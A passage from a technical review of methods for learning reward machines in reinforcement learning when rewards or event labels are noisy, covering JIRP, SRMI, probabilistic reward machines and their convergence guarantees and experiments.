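ISA agents also use the noisy detections to track their place in the machine, so the returns do not separate tracking mistakes from learning errors. The experiment with fixed cut-offs suggests that learning is the larger problem, at least on Coffee. With a confidence of 0.8 and a cut-off of 0.7, the agent accepted every detection as true, as ISA does, and three detectors were noisy instead of one. It still performed well, using a learner that could leave some traces unexplained.

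For JIRP, the closest test is in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, which uses a version that revises its estimate of the event labels as the agent explores. This version converged better than one that never revised its estimate. The result fits the workspace example, in which wrong labels that are never revised can leave the learner with no machine to find.

### JIRP with noisy rewards

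Corazza and colleagues kept the labels correct and varied the rewards. In their Mining task, the agent must find equipment, collect gold or platinum and take it to a market without stepping into a trap. The rewards average 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but vary with the purity of the ore and the market price. The same sequence of labels, ending in a platinum sale, may earn 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next.

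If the reward comes from a continuous range, two sales almost never earn exactly the same amount, so JIRP reaches a contradiction the first time a sequence ending in a sale repeats. A wrong event label causes a contradiction only if the altered sequence happens to match another.

In the second task, Harvest, the agent plants, waters, harvests and sells crops, and the average reward depends on the condition of the field at harvest. The label at each step is the complete transition, including the state and the action, so the agent rarely sees a long sequence twice. Direct contradictions are therefore less common, but a machine can fit the varying rewards only by using extra states to tell the histories apart.

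Corazza and colleagues ran each method ten times per task. With noisy rewards, JIRP timed out on both tasks while trying to infer larger and larger machines, whereas SRMI reached an optimal policy. When they removed the noise but left the tasks otherwise unchanged, JIRP did as well as the other methods. This comparison is cleaner than the one for ISA on RGBC, because the same learner succeeds on the same task without the noise. The experiment did not include wrong event labels, so it provides no direct evidence about their effect.

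### Learners that predict the next label

A learner can also give up exact consistency and choose a machine for how well it predicts what the agent will detect next. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019) take this approach in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. Their reasoning is that a machine that remembers the right things about the past should narrow down the possible next labels. For each machine state $u$ and current label $\ell$, the learner collects the set $N_{u,\ell}$ of all labels that ever came next in the traces. It then looks for a machine, with a fixed maximum number of states, that minimises

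$$\sum_{\text{traces}} \; \sum_{\text{steps } t} \log \left| N_{u_t, \ell_t} \right|.$$

A set with one member contributes nothing to the sum, because the next label is then certain.

This objective does not depend on rewards, so random rewards do not change the machine's structure. Corazza and colleagues therefore list such methods separately from those they call fragile under noisy rewards. The cap on the number of states also prevents the runaway growth seen in JIRP, and a solution still exists when outcomes contradict each other.

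False labels still affect the objective, because $N_{u,\ell}$ records whether a label ever appeared, not how often. Suppose the agent passes through a given state and label 1,000 times and an empty label always follows, so the contribution to the sum is 0. If the detector instead falsely reports coffee once, the set has two members, and each of the 1,000 steps contributes log 2, or 693 in total. A single error therefore counts as much as if coffee followed half the time. The learner can reduce this total by using one of its limited number of states to isolate the history that preceded the error, but that leaves fewer states for the task.

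Parac and colleagues include this method among those that assume a deterministic labelling function and "cannot handle label noise". They did not test it, since ISA was the only other method in their comparison that learns a machine. The calculation above suggests that noise would cause problems, but how much worse the policy would be is an open question.

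## Stochastic reward machines

Corazza and colleagues handled random rewards by replacing the fixed number on each move with a probability distribution and adapting JIRP's solver to match. They presented the method at the AAAI conference in 2022 and published an extended version with proofs in 2025.

A stochastic reward machine is a tuple

$$\langle U, u_0, 2^{\mathcal{P}}, O, \delta, \sigma \rangle.$$

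The states $U$, the initial state $u_0$ and the propositions $\mathcal{P}$ are as before, and the transition function $\delta : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U$ is still deterministic. $O$ is a finite set of probability distributions, and $\sigma : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to O$ assigns one of them to each state-label pair. When the machine reads label $\ell$ in state $u$, it moves to $\delta(u, \ell)$, and the agent receives a reward drawn from $\sigma(u, \ell)$. Corazza and colleagues focus on continuous distributions over bounded intervals. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every interval is a single point.

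Their Mining task corresponds to this machine:

| From | Label | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | equipment | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | gold | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | platinum | $u_3$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ | market | $u_T$ | uniform on [0.8, 1.2] |
| $u_3$ | market | $u_T$ | uniform on [0.9, 1.3] |
| any state | trap | $u_T$ | 0 |

Any other label leaves the machine in its current state and earns 0, and the episode ends in $u_T$. (The paper is inconsistent about which ore is worth more. Its text gives platinum the higher price, as in the table, but its worked example pays the lower one. The method works the same either way.)

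A probabilistic reward machine has random state transitions instead of random rewards. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it with a finite set of reward values, which would exclude a reward such as a continuous price.

If the agent already has the machine, the only change QRM needs is to update each machine state with a reward sampled from $\sigma(u, \ell)$ instead of a fixed reward. Q-learning works with random rewards as long as their distribution depends only on the current state, action and next state, which is true once the agent combines its own state with the machine's.

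### Why the mean is enough

Two stochastic reward machines are equivalent in expectation if, for every sequence of labels, the distributions they output at each step have the same mean. For example, a machine that gives a reward of exactly 1 for gold is equivalent in expectation to one that gives a random reward between 0.8 and 1.2 with a mean of 1.

Corazza and colleagues prove that equivalent machines have the same optimal policy in the same environment. Let $\mu(u, \ell)$ be the mean of $\sigma(u, \ell)$. For any policy,

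$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \mu(u_t, \ell_t)\right].$$

The equation holds because the reward drawn at one step has no effect on what happens next. A low price for gold does not change the agent's position, the machine's state or the next label. Only the mean of each reward therefore affects the sum, and policies have the same ranking under any two machines with the same means. The two machines may have different numbers of states, since replacing every distribution with its mean turns both into ordinary reward machines that output the same rewards.

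A learner can therefore ignore the shape of each distribution and estimate only its mean. Corazza and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary reward machine with the correct means would serve the agent equally well. They keep the distributions partly so that a human reader can learn something about the rewards from them. However, their algorithm gives every output distribution the same width, even when the reward is always 0, so the reader learns little beyond the means.

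### Consistency within a noise bound

JIRP rejects a machine if any reward differs from its prediction. Corazza and colleagues allow a margin. They assume that the agent knows a bound $\epsilon$ on the noise, for example from a sensor's stated measurement error. A trace with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$ is $\epsilon$-consistent with a machine that outputs distributions $d_1, \dots, d_k$ if

$$|r_i - \mathbb{E}[d_i]| \leq \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

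The bound, 0.2 in Mining, is half the width of the widest reward distribution in the environment. It applies to every step, so a step whose reward is always 0 has the same margin as a sale. A machine that predicts 1 for selling gold is consistent with a price of 0.85 but not with 0.75.

### How SRMI infers a machine

The inference method, Stochastic Reward Machine Inference (SRMI), keeps two sets of traces. *A* contains every trace so far and *X* only the counterexamples. Starting from some hypothesis machine, it repeats these steps:

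1. Run an episode of QRM with the hypothesis and add the trace to *A*.
2. If the trace is $\epsilon$-consistent with the hypothesis, go back to step 1. Otherwise add it to *X*.
3. Try to make the hypothesis consistent with all of *X* by shifting its predicted rewards, without changing its states or moves.
4. If no shift works, infer the smallest machine that is $\epsilon$-consistent with *X*.
5. Re-estimate the predicted rewards from the traces in *A*, reset the value functions, and go back to step 1.

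Step 3 takes little computation. With the moves fixed, each stored trace follows a known path through the machine, so the algorithm can group the rewards by transition. A suitable shift exists exactly when the largest and smallest rewards on each transition differ by at most $2\epsilon$.

Step 4 reuses JIRP's formula. Its first three constraints, on the initial state, the moves and the path of each stored trace, stay the same. Only the fourth, on rewards, changes, and $o_{p,\ell}$ now stands for the mean reward on label $\ell$ in state $p$. If a stored trace records reward $r$ for $\ell$ after the label sequence $\lambda$, then for every state $p$

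$$x_{\lambda,p} \rightarrow |o_{p,\ell} - r| \leq \epsilon,$$

where JIRP requires $o_{p,\ell} = r$. Because the constraint is now an inequality between real numbers, Corazza and colleagues use Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables. Like JIRP, SRMI starts with one state and adds another only when the solver finds no solution.

Suppose the first hypothesis in Mining has a single state and always predicts a reward of 0. The agent finds equipment, then platinum, and sells the platinum for 1.05. This trace is a counterexample, but changing the prediction for "market" to 1.05 repairs the hypothesis. In a later episode, the agent reaches the market with nothing to sell and earns 0. No single prediction lies within 0.2 of both 1.05 and 0, so SRMI has to change the structure. Z3 finds no solution with one state but finds one with two, such as a machine in which finding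 platinum leads to a second state where the reward for "market" is about 1.05. When the agent later brings platinum to the market without having found equipment, it earns 0, and the structure has to change again.

SRMI may treat gold and platinum alike for some time, since a single state for "carrying ore" explains both as long as the sale prices in *X* are no more than 0.4 apart. It needs a separate state for each ore only after a gold sale near 0.8 and a platinum sale near 1.3. If the agent makes one sale of each, the probability that the prices differ by more than 0.4 is 1 in 32. After ten sales of each, the probability that at least one pair of gold and platinum prices differs by that much is about 76%. Even then, SRMI may not separate the two ores at once, because steps 3 and 4 use only the counterexamples in *X*.

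### Why SRMI re-estimates the means

The solver may return any means that satisfy the constraints, including some that are far from the true means. Corazza and colleagues illustrate this with a one-state machine whose reward is between 0 and 1 on label $\ell_1$ and between 10 and 100 on label $\ell_2$. The wider interval determines the bound, so $\epsilon = 45$. Any predicted mean for $\ell_1$ from −44 to 45 is then consistent with every possible reward for that label.

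If the distributions are symmetric, the true means are 0.5 and 55. An agent that predicts a reward of 45 for $\ell_1$ and can produce $\ell_1$ twice in the time it takes to produce $\ell_2$ once would choose $\ell_1$. It would expect a total reward of about 90 but receive about 1. No reward on $\ell_1$ would contradict the prediction, because all of them lie within 45 of it.

The estimation step corrects such errors with the larger set *A*. SRMI runs the hypothesis on every trace in *A* that is consistent with it and collects the rewards $R(u, \ell)$ that fall on each transition. It then sets the predicted mean to the midrange,

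$$\mu' = \frac{\max R(u,\ell) + \min R(u,\ell)}{2}.$$

As more rewards on $\ell_1$ accumulate, their minimum approaches 0 and their maximum approaches 1, so the estimate approaches 0.5.

The ordinary average would also approach 0.5, but it can break consistency. If four gold sales earn 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2, their average is 0.9, which is more than 0.2 away from 1.2. The midrange of 1.0 is within 0.2 of all four. The midrange is also more accurate for uniformly distributed prices, with a standard error of about 0.013 after 20 gold sales, compared with 0.026 for the average.

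The midrange is a poor estimate of the mean when the distribution is asymmetric. If gold usually yields a reward of 0.85 but occasionally 1.2, the mean is well below the middle of the range. For this case, Corazza and colleagues keep two machines with the same structure. One uses midranges to detect counterexamples, and the other uses averages to supply the rewards for QRM.

SRMI re-estimates the means only after a counterexample, and each time it also resets the value functions. This happens less and less often. When the estimate for a uniformly distributed price is based on *n* sales, the chance that the next sale's price falls outside the predicted interval is on the order of 1/*n*.

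### What the noise must not hide

A wide margin can make two different rewards look like one. Corazza and colleagues exclude this with an assumption about the environment's distributions. Take any two of them, with ranges $[a_i, b_i]$ and $[a_j, b_j]$. If some number $\mu$ satisfies

$$[a_i, b_i] \cup [a_j, b_j] \subseteq [\mu - \epsilon, \mu + \epsilon],$$

then the two distributions must have the same mean. In other words, if a single interval of width $2\epsilon$ covers both, confusing them must be harmless.

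| Two rewards | $2\epsilon$ | Width needed to cover both | Means | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0.8, 1.2] and on [0.9, 1.3] | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 and 1.1 | Holds |
| Uniform on [0.1, 0.9] and on [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Holds |
| Uniform on [0.1, 0.2] and on [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 0.15 and 0.5 | Fails |
| Always 0, and 1 with probability 0.9 but otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0.9 | Fails |

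Two distributions of the maximum width always pass if one is shifted from the other, however slightly, because together they span an interval wider than $2\epsilon$. But a small shift takes a long time to detect. If the two prices in Mining differed by 0.01 on average instead of 0.1, only one pair of sales in 3,200 would be more than 0.4 apart.

The last row of the table follows from the paper's definitions but does not appear in the paper. It describes the unreliable coffee machine from Yu and colleagues. The agent earns 0 for reaching the office without coffee. With coffee, it earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. A one-state machine that predicts 0.5 for "office" is within 0.5 of all these rewards, so SRMI never adds a state for "coffee in hand". This machine predicts the same reward with or without coffee, so the agent has no reason to fetch any.

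Yu and colleagues draw this task as a stochastic reward machine with a uniformly distributed reward. If that distribution ranged from 0 to 1, the assumption would fail for the same reason. A stochastic reward machine can therefore represent the task, but SRMI is not guaranteed to learn it.

Such failures could be common, because most steps in these tasks give a reward of exactly 0. If the most variable reward can also be 0, a single interval covers both that reward and the constant 0, and the assumption fails unless the variable reward averages 0 too. This doesn't happen in Mining, because the reward for a sale is never less than 0.8. Corazza and colleagues say they are convinced that a large class of practical problems meets the assumption, but they don't survey any. Some restriction on the noise is necessary, though, because earlier work they cite shows that learning is impossible if rewards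 can be corrupted arbitrarily.

### The convergence theorem

If the assumption holds and the agent keeps taking a random action with some small probability at each step, SRMI converges in the limit to a machine that is equivalent in expectation to the true one. It therefore also converges to an optimal policy.

The proof resembles JIRP's. Random actions ensure that the agent repeats every possible trajectory infinitely often, so if the hypothesis has the wrong structure, the agent will eventually produce a trace that no shift can repair. Stored counterexamples permanently rule out each abandoned structure, so the structure eventually stops changing. After that, the assumption guarantees that all rewards collected on the same transition have the same mean, and the midrange converges to that mean.

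The theorem also needs long episodes. In an environment with $|S|$ states and a true machine with $|U|$ states, the proof requires a length of at least

$$2^{|S|+1}(|U| + 1) - 1.$$

That is 111 steps for a machine with six states and an environment with three, and about 2 × 10<sup>33</sup> steps for a two-state machine for the Coffee task in OfficeWorld, which has 108 squares. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may well succeed with far shorter episodes, though the theorem does not cover them. It also does not estimate how many episodes SRMI needs.

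### Averaging the noise away

Corazza and colleagues use a simpler remedy as their baseline, which is to remove the noise before inferring the machine. When a counterexample appears, the agent interrupts QRM and repeats the same trajectory until it has enough samples of each reward. It averages the samples, merges averages that seem to estimate the same mean, and passes the result to JIRP's inference method for ordinary reward machines. The required number of repetitions depends on the noise bound and the smallest difference between two means, both of which the agent must know.

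In Mining, the baseline repeats each counterexample 20 times. For a uniform price with a range of 0.4, the average of 20 sales lies within 0.05 of the true mean about 95% of the time. This is just enough to distinguish gold from platinum, whose mean prices differ by 0.1. SRMI can use a counterexample immediately, without these repetitions.

Repeating a trajectory may also be impractical if the environment is random, because the same actions can have different results. In the crop-growing task Harvest, the field is in good, medium or bad condition. From each condition, one next condition has a probability of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. Because the labels include these conditions, a repetition counts only if the field goes through the same conditions in the same order. In a 20-step episode, about four of the changes will be unlikely ones. The chance of repeating such an episode exactly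 is 0.8<sup>16</sup> × 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or about one in 355,000, so collecting five copies would take nearly two million attempts.

### Results on Mining and Harvest

Corazza and colleagues compared the three methods by reward per episode, averaged over the last 100 episodes, and plotted the median and the middle half of the ten runs.

| Task | Steps plotted | SRMI | Averaging baseline | JIRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
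| Mining | 3 million | Optimal policy, fastest | Slower (20 repetitions) | Times out |
| Harvest | 25,000 | Optimal policy | Stuck collecting samples (5 repetitions) | Times out |
| Either task without noise | As above | Same as the others | Same as the others | Same as the others |

Harvest is the more informative comparison. The baseline needed only five copies of each counterexample and still could not collect them. Corazza and colleagues chose the task because it makes such repetition nearly impossible, so the result does not show how often this problem occurs in practice. Judging by the published reward ranges, Harvest also comfortably satisfies SRMI's assumption. A sale gives a reward between 1.6 and 2.4, and breaking the cycle gives a penalty between 0.8 and 1.2, so neither is easily confused with 0.

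On Mining, SRMI reached an average reward of about 1, which Corazza and colleagues treat as optimal. They do not report the machines it inferred. An agent that treated gold and platinum as the same ore would receive nearly the same reward, so this result does not show whether SRMI learned to distinguish them.

Corazza and colleagues conclude from the results without noise that SRMI has no runtime penalty when rewards are fixed. But the plots measure steps in the environment, so they show only that SRMI needs no extra experience. They do not show that Z3 solves SRMI's formulas as quickly as JIRP's solver would.

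The extended version adds a comparison with two deep-learning methods that do not infer a machine. One is a double deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. It received the last 200 labels as input. The other is deep hierarchical reinforcement learning, which learns a separate policy for each move of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. SRMI did much better than both, even though Corazza and colleagues gave the hierarchical method the structure of the true machine, which SRMI had to infer. Yu and colleagues explain that hierarchical methods of this kind can settle on a suboptimal policy even in simple tasks, because they optimise each part of the task without regard to what comes next, which makes the hierarchical method's failure less surprising.

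### Limits and later work

SRMI depends on an accurate noise bound. Suppose a coffee delivery earns a reward between 0.9 and 1.1, so the correct bound is 0.1. If the agent uses 0.05 instead, no machine of any size can fit two deliveries with the same labels but rewards of 0.92 and 1.08.

Setting the bound high to be safe causes different problems. With a bound of 0.2, any estimate between 0.9 and 1.1 is consistent with every delivery. If the first delivery earns 0.92, the estimate may stay there indefinitely, because SRMI re-estimates only after a counterexample and deliveries no longer produce any. Re-estimating periodically would solve this. No such fix exists once the bound reaches 0.55, because a single interval then covers both a delivery and a reward of 0, and the machine no longer needs to track the coffee.

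The margin for rewards also does little to handle wrong event labels. If the detector misses a coffee, two episodes can still have the same labels but rewards of about 1 and 0. These rewards differ by far more than $2\epsilon$, so SRMI faces the same contradiction as JIRP. Widening the margin enough to cover the error would again hide the difference between having coffee and not having it. A label error does no immediate harm only if it changes the reward by less than the noise does, for example when the detector mistakes gold for platinum. Parac and colleagues therefore list SRMI among the methods that cannot handle label noise, unlike their own learner, PROB-IRM.

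Solving time is harder to assess, because Corazza and colleagues don't report it apart from JIRP's failures. SRMI avoids the solver whenever a shift is enough, but a new structure still requires a search over machine sizes, with a formula that grows with every stored counterexample. PROB-IRM gives some idea of how quickly solving time can rise, although it uses a different solver and handles a different kind of noise. Its solver took less than 1% of the training time on Coffee and CoffeeMail, but an average of 27% on VisitABCD at a sensor confidence of 0.8, and 75% in the worst case.

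Later work replaces convergence in the limit with guarantees after a finite number of steps, but under other restrictions. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) studies machines whose rewards follow unknown distributions on [0, 1] and whose transitions may also be random. It bounds the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment and the machine from the start. The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 times as many steps, the bound on the average loss per step is about a tenth as large. The agent observes the machine's state at every step, so it has to learn the machine's transitions and rewards but, unlike SRMI, does not have to work out from traces which states exist.

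Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, do infer hidden states. In a regular decision process, a hidden finite automaton determines the probabilities of the next observation and the reward. Their algorithm reconstructs the automaton from a fixed set of recorded episodes, and they calculate how many episodes are enough to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The theory requires episodes of a fixed length and a finite set of possible rewards. Mining's continuous prices meet the second requirement only if they are rounded, but the unreliable coffee machine already meets it because its reward is always 0 or 1. The method also compares the probabilities of rewards instead of their ranges, so it can in principle distinguish a reward that is always 0 from one that is usually 1.

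The number of episodes needed depends on how easily two hidden states can be distinguished from the data. Deb and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the first observation indicates whether the goal is above or below the far end of a corridor. The agent has to remember this observation while it walks the corridor, where everything it sees is the same in both cases. Under the measure of difference that earlier algorithms used, the two cases become exponentially harder to distinguish as the number of states grows. Deb and colleagues introduce a measure that avoids this dependence and needs exponentially fewer samples in environments where simple patterns in the episodes can separate the states.

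## Probabilistic reward machines

In a stochastic reward machine, the event labels determine the state, and only the reward is random. But some chance events have effects that outlast a single reward. Bourel and colleagues mention a key that may need several turns to open a door. After the label "key turned", the door is either open or still locked, and it stays that way until the agent tries again. A probabilistic reward machine models such events by making the transitions between states random.

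Dohmen, Topper and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple

$$\langle \mathcal{P}, \Gamma, U, u_0, \delta, \varrho \rangle.$$

The propositions $\mathcal{P}$, the states $U$ and the initial state $u_0$ are as before, and $\Gamma$ is a finite set of rewards. When the machine reads label $\ell$ in state $u$, it moves to $u'$ with probability $\delta(u, \ell, u')$, and the agent receives the reward $\varrho(u, \ell, u')$.

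Their example is the weak-coffee task, in which one in ten cups from a coffee machine is weak and the office rejects the weak ones. Yu and colleagues later used this example in their survey.

| From | Label | Probability | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | coffee | 0.9 | $u_1$ (good cup) | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee | 0.1 | $u_2$ (weak cup) | 0 |
| $u_1$ | office | 1 | end | 1 |
| $u_2$ | office | 1 | end | 0 |
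| $u_0$, $u_1$ or $u_2$ | decoration | 1 | end | 0 |

Any other label leaves the reward machine in its current state. The random transition happens at the coffee machine, but both cups give a reward of 0 there, so the agent finds out which cup it has only at the office.

### Delivering the same cup twice

If the agent delivers each cup once, only the mean reward matters, so it makes no difference whether the cup or the reward is random. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025) uses a variant in which bad coffee earns 0.1 and the agent can bring soda instead, which always earns 1. Coffee earns 0.91 on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, soda is better unless fetching it takes at least ten more steps than fetching coffee.

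The difference appears when the agent can deliver the same cup more than once. Suppose the episode continues after a delivery, and the agent leaves the office and returns with the same cup. A weak cup fails both times, whereas the second attempt could succeed if the reward were drawn independently at each delivery.

| Rewards for the two deliveries | Random cup | Independent random rewards |
|---|---|---|
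| 1, then 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1, then 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0, then 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Each delivery earns 0.9 on average in both columns, but the best policy differs. After a rejection, an agent with a random cup should fetch a new one, while an agent facing independent draws should try again. No stochastic reward machine can represent the first column, because the machine's state depends only on the labels, which are the same whether or not the office accepts the cup.

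The paper's formal definition excludes this case. Dohmen and colleagues draw the reward at step $k$ from a distribution that depends on the labels up to $k$, and they require the probability of a reward sequence to be the product of the probabilities at each step. Two rejections would then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The weak-coffee task meets this requirement because only one delivery can earn a reward. Their learning algorithm is less restrictive than the definition because it records past rewards as well as past labels.

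### An observation table with frequencies

The algorithm adapts L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 method for learning a finite automaton. L\* assumes a teacher who can answer two kinds of questions. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular word. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and the teacher gives a counterexample if it is not.

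L\* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is a possible beginning of a word, each column is a possible ending, and each cell records whether the automaton accepts the two joined together. L\* treats beginnings with identical rows as leading to the same state, because no ending in the table distinguishes them.

With random rewards, one answer per cell is not enough. Dohmen and colleagues therefore follow a version of L\* for learning MDPs from samples. A row is now a history of labels and rewards, a column ends in a label, and the cell counts how often each reward followed. For the weak-coffee task, leaving out the empty labels, the table could eventually contain these frequencies of a reward of 1:

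| History (label/reward) | Then office | Then coffee/0, office |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0% | 90% |
| coffee/0 | 90% | 90% |
| coffee/0, office/1 | 0% | 0% |
| coffee/0, office/0 | 0% | 0% |

The table is ready when it meets two conditions. The first is that it is closed, meaning that every observed one-step extension of a row resembles some row already in the table. If the table contained only "nothing yet", the extension coffee/0 would resemble no row, because the office then earns 1 in 90% of cases. The algorithm would therefore add coffee/0.

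The table is consistent if similar rows stay similar after the same label and reward. With "office" as the only column, "nothing yet" looks the same as a finished delivery, because both earn 0 at the office. But if the agent then picks up coffee, its next visit to the office earns 1 in 90% of cases from "nothing yet" and never from a finished delivery. The algorithm therefore adds the second column, which separates the two.

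### When two rows differ

Sampled frequencies are never exactly equal, so the algorithm needs a statistical test. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. Suppose that one history has $N$ samples in a given column and another has $N'$, and that a reward $\gamma$ followed $n_\gamma$ and $n'_\gamma$ times. The two cells differ if, for some $\gamma$,

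$$\left| \frac{n_\gamma}{N} - \frac{n'_\gamma}{N'} \right| > \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \tfrac{2}{\alpha}} \left( \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N'}} \right),$$

where α sets the tolerated error rate. Both cells must contain data. (Dohmen and colleagues' definition joins this requirement to the inequality with "or", which would make any two sampled cells different. They explain later that the test cannot separate two histories if either has no data, so they presumably mean "and".)

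For example, one delivery might earn a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, while another always earns it. With α = 0.01, the square root in the test is about 1.63. If both histories have $N$ samples and the frequencies match the true probabilities, the test distinguishes them only when 0.1 > 3.26/√$N$, so each history needs about 1,060 samples.

However, Dohmen and colleagues recommend a value of α that shrinks as data accumulates, $1/M^3$, where $M$ is the number of samples so far. The algorithm repeats the test many times, and a fixed α would keep producing false differences. The stricter value requires more samples:

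| Chances of a reward of 1 | Samples per history, α = 0.01 | Samples per history, α = 1/M³ with M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 0% | 14 | 105 |
| 90% and 50% | 67 | 527 |
| 90% and 100% | 1,060 | about 8,430 |

If the agent collected nothing but these two histories, separating 90% from 100% would still take about 5,750 samples of each.

The first row of the table covers the task on which SRMI can fail because it checks only the range of the rewards. Comparing reward frequencies distinguishes office visits with coffee from those without it after a few dozen visits.

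Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary to detect small differences because it ignores how little frequencies near 0% or 100% vary. A standard two-proportion test would distinguish 90% from 100% at the 0.01 level with about 64 samples each. Dohmen and colleagues suggest that another notion of statistical difference might work better in practice.

The algorithm treats two rows as compatible until the test finds a difference between them. Compatibility is not transitive. For example, with 1,100 samples per row and α = 0.01, the test can distinguish a chance of 100% from one of 90%, but 95% is compatible with both. To resolve this ambiguity, the algorithm assigns each row a representative, which is the compatible row with the most data.

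### Building the hypothesis

Each state of the hypothesis machine pairs a representative row with the last reward received. From the state for history $r$, the probability of receiving reward $\gamma$ on label $\ell$ is its observed frequency, and the next state is the representative of $r\ell\gamma$ paired with $\gamma$. If a label has too few samples in some state, the machine moves to a sink state.

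The example table has three distinct kinds of row, but they produce four states because a finished delivery appears once with a last reward of 1 and once with a last reward of 0. The definition requires the extra state because it allows only one reward for each combination of state, label and next state. An accepted cup and a rejected cup therefore cannot lead from the same state to the same end state.

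### Queries without a teacher

Angluin's learner can submit any word as a query, but an agent has to produce the labels by moving around. To answer a membership query, Dohmen and colleagues train the agent to generate the requested sequence. They build a temporary reward machine with one state for each stage of the query. When the next requested label appears, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and moves to the next state. Otherwise it stays in the same state. The agent learns to produce the labels through Q-learning, while the table records the real rewards.

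The temporary machine requires the labels to appear in the right order, but other labels may come between them. An agent that should produce "coffee, office" can visit the mail room on the way and still collect the full training reward. The table records what happened, so the detour doesn't corrupt the data, but it may leave the requested cell empty.

A query can also include past rewards, which the agent cannot control. To learn what follows a rejected delivery, the agent has to keep delivering coffee until some cups turn out weak. Collecting 1,060 samples after a rejection takes about 10,600 deliveries.

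No teacher answers the equivalence queries either. The agent runs the hypothesis alongside the environment while learning a policy, and looks for a sequence of labels and rewards that the hypothesis rules out. Sequences that reach the sink state also count as counterexamples, so the algorithm collects the data it is missing. It stops if a preset number of runs produces no counterexample.

This criterion does not detect wrong probabilities. Suppose a hypothesis merges a coffee machine that fails 10% of the time with one that fails half the time, because the table had too few samples to separate them. Every sequence of rewards is still possible under the merged machine, so no run can rule it out, and the algorithm may stop without correcting the error.

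The pseudocode has another weakness when the agent can offer the same cup twice. It draws the hypothesis machine's next move at random, separately from the reward the environment gives. The office may reject the cup while the hypothesis machine moves to the state for an accepted one. The agent then updates its values for the wrong state. Selecting the move that matches the observed reward would avoid this, and the algorithm's hypotheses always have exactly one such move.

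### Which machines the algorithm can recover

Dohmen and colleagues call a machine reward-deterministic if the current state, the label and the observed reward together determine the next state. Their drawing of the weak-coffee task lacks this property, because the label "coffee" gives a reward of 0 whether it leads to a good cup or a weak one. The algorithm still always produces a reward-deterministic machine.

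This does no harm in the weak-coffee task. The learned machine always moves from "no coffee" to "coffee of unknown quality", and the randomness appears at the office. The same approach works when the agent can offer a cup twice. The first delivery leads to either "known to be good" or "known to be weak", and later deliveries of that cup have a deterministic result.

Other hidden moves have no finite equivalent of this kind. Suppose every cup starts out good but has a 10% chance of going cold at each step, and the office rejects cold coffee. A probabilistic reward machine needs only a few states for this: no coffee, hot coffee, cold coffee and the end states. A delivery after $n$ steps succeeds with probability $0.9^n$. The agent earns 0 on every step until then, so a reward-deterministic machine has to count the steps, using a different state for every $n$.

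The algorithm would therefore keep adding states as it received more data, up to the length of an episode. At α = 0.01, distinguishing 10 steps from 11 takes about 8,700 samples of each, and distinguishing 20 from 21 takes about 72,000. An approximate machine with a few dozen states might be good enough to act on, but it would hide a simple rule.

This limits the convergence theorem. Dohmen and colleagues state that if some probabilistic reward machine with $k$ states describes the rewards and episodes last at least $k^2 + 1$ steps, the hypotheses almost surely converge to that machine or an equivalent one. If the environment cannot produce every sequence of labels, the hypotheses become correct only on the sequences that can occur, which is all the agent needs. The theorem does not restrict the true machine, but its proof relies on a result for MDPs in which the observed label determines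 the next state, and that result does not cover the cooling coffee example.

The minimum episode length also looks too short for a large grid. For the five-state weak-coffee machine it is 26 steps, but a 26-step episode can't reach coffee that is 40 steps away. The lemma behind the condition uses the number of states in the whole MDP. With 108 squares and five machine states, there are 540 states, which gives a minimum of about 290,000 steps.

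Dohmen and colleagues also argue that random transitions make machines more compact. They prove that any reward-deterministic machine with $n$ states can be replaced by an ordinary machine with at most on the order of $2^n$ states, provided the randomness is moved into the environment. They present this growth as necessary for ordinary machines, but the theorem gives only an upper bound and doesn't show that any task needs that many states.

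### Experiments

Dohmen and colleagues describe the paper's contribution as mainly theoretical, and their experiments are small. On the weak-coffee task, the algorithm inferred the four-state machine, with probabilities of 0.91 for an accepted delivery and 0.09 for a rejected one. In other small environments, it consistently learned the machine in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. Its running time grew exponentially with the number of machine states and linearly with the number of transitions. They do not compare the algorithm with another learner.

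The kind of label affected learning more than the size of the environment did. When the labels described the agent's actions, the agent could produce any label at any time, and a larger environment made little difference. When they described places, such as the coffee machine, some label sequences became very unlikely in a large environment, and the algorithm struggled to learn the correct machine because it cannot distinguish a sequence the agent has not yet produced from an impossible one. Dohmen and colleagues suggest adding an oracle that determines whether a sequence is possible.

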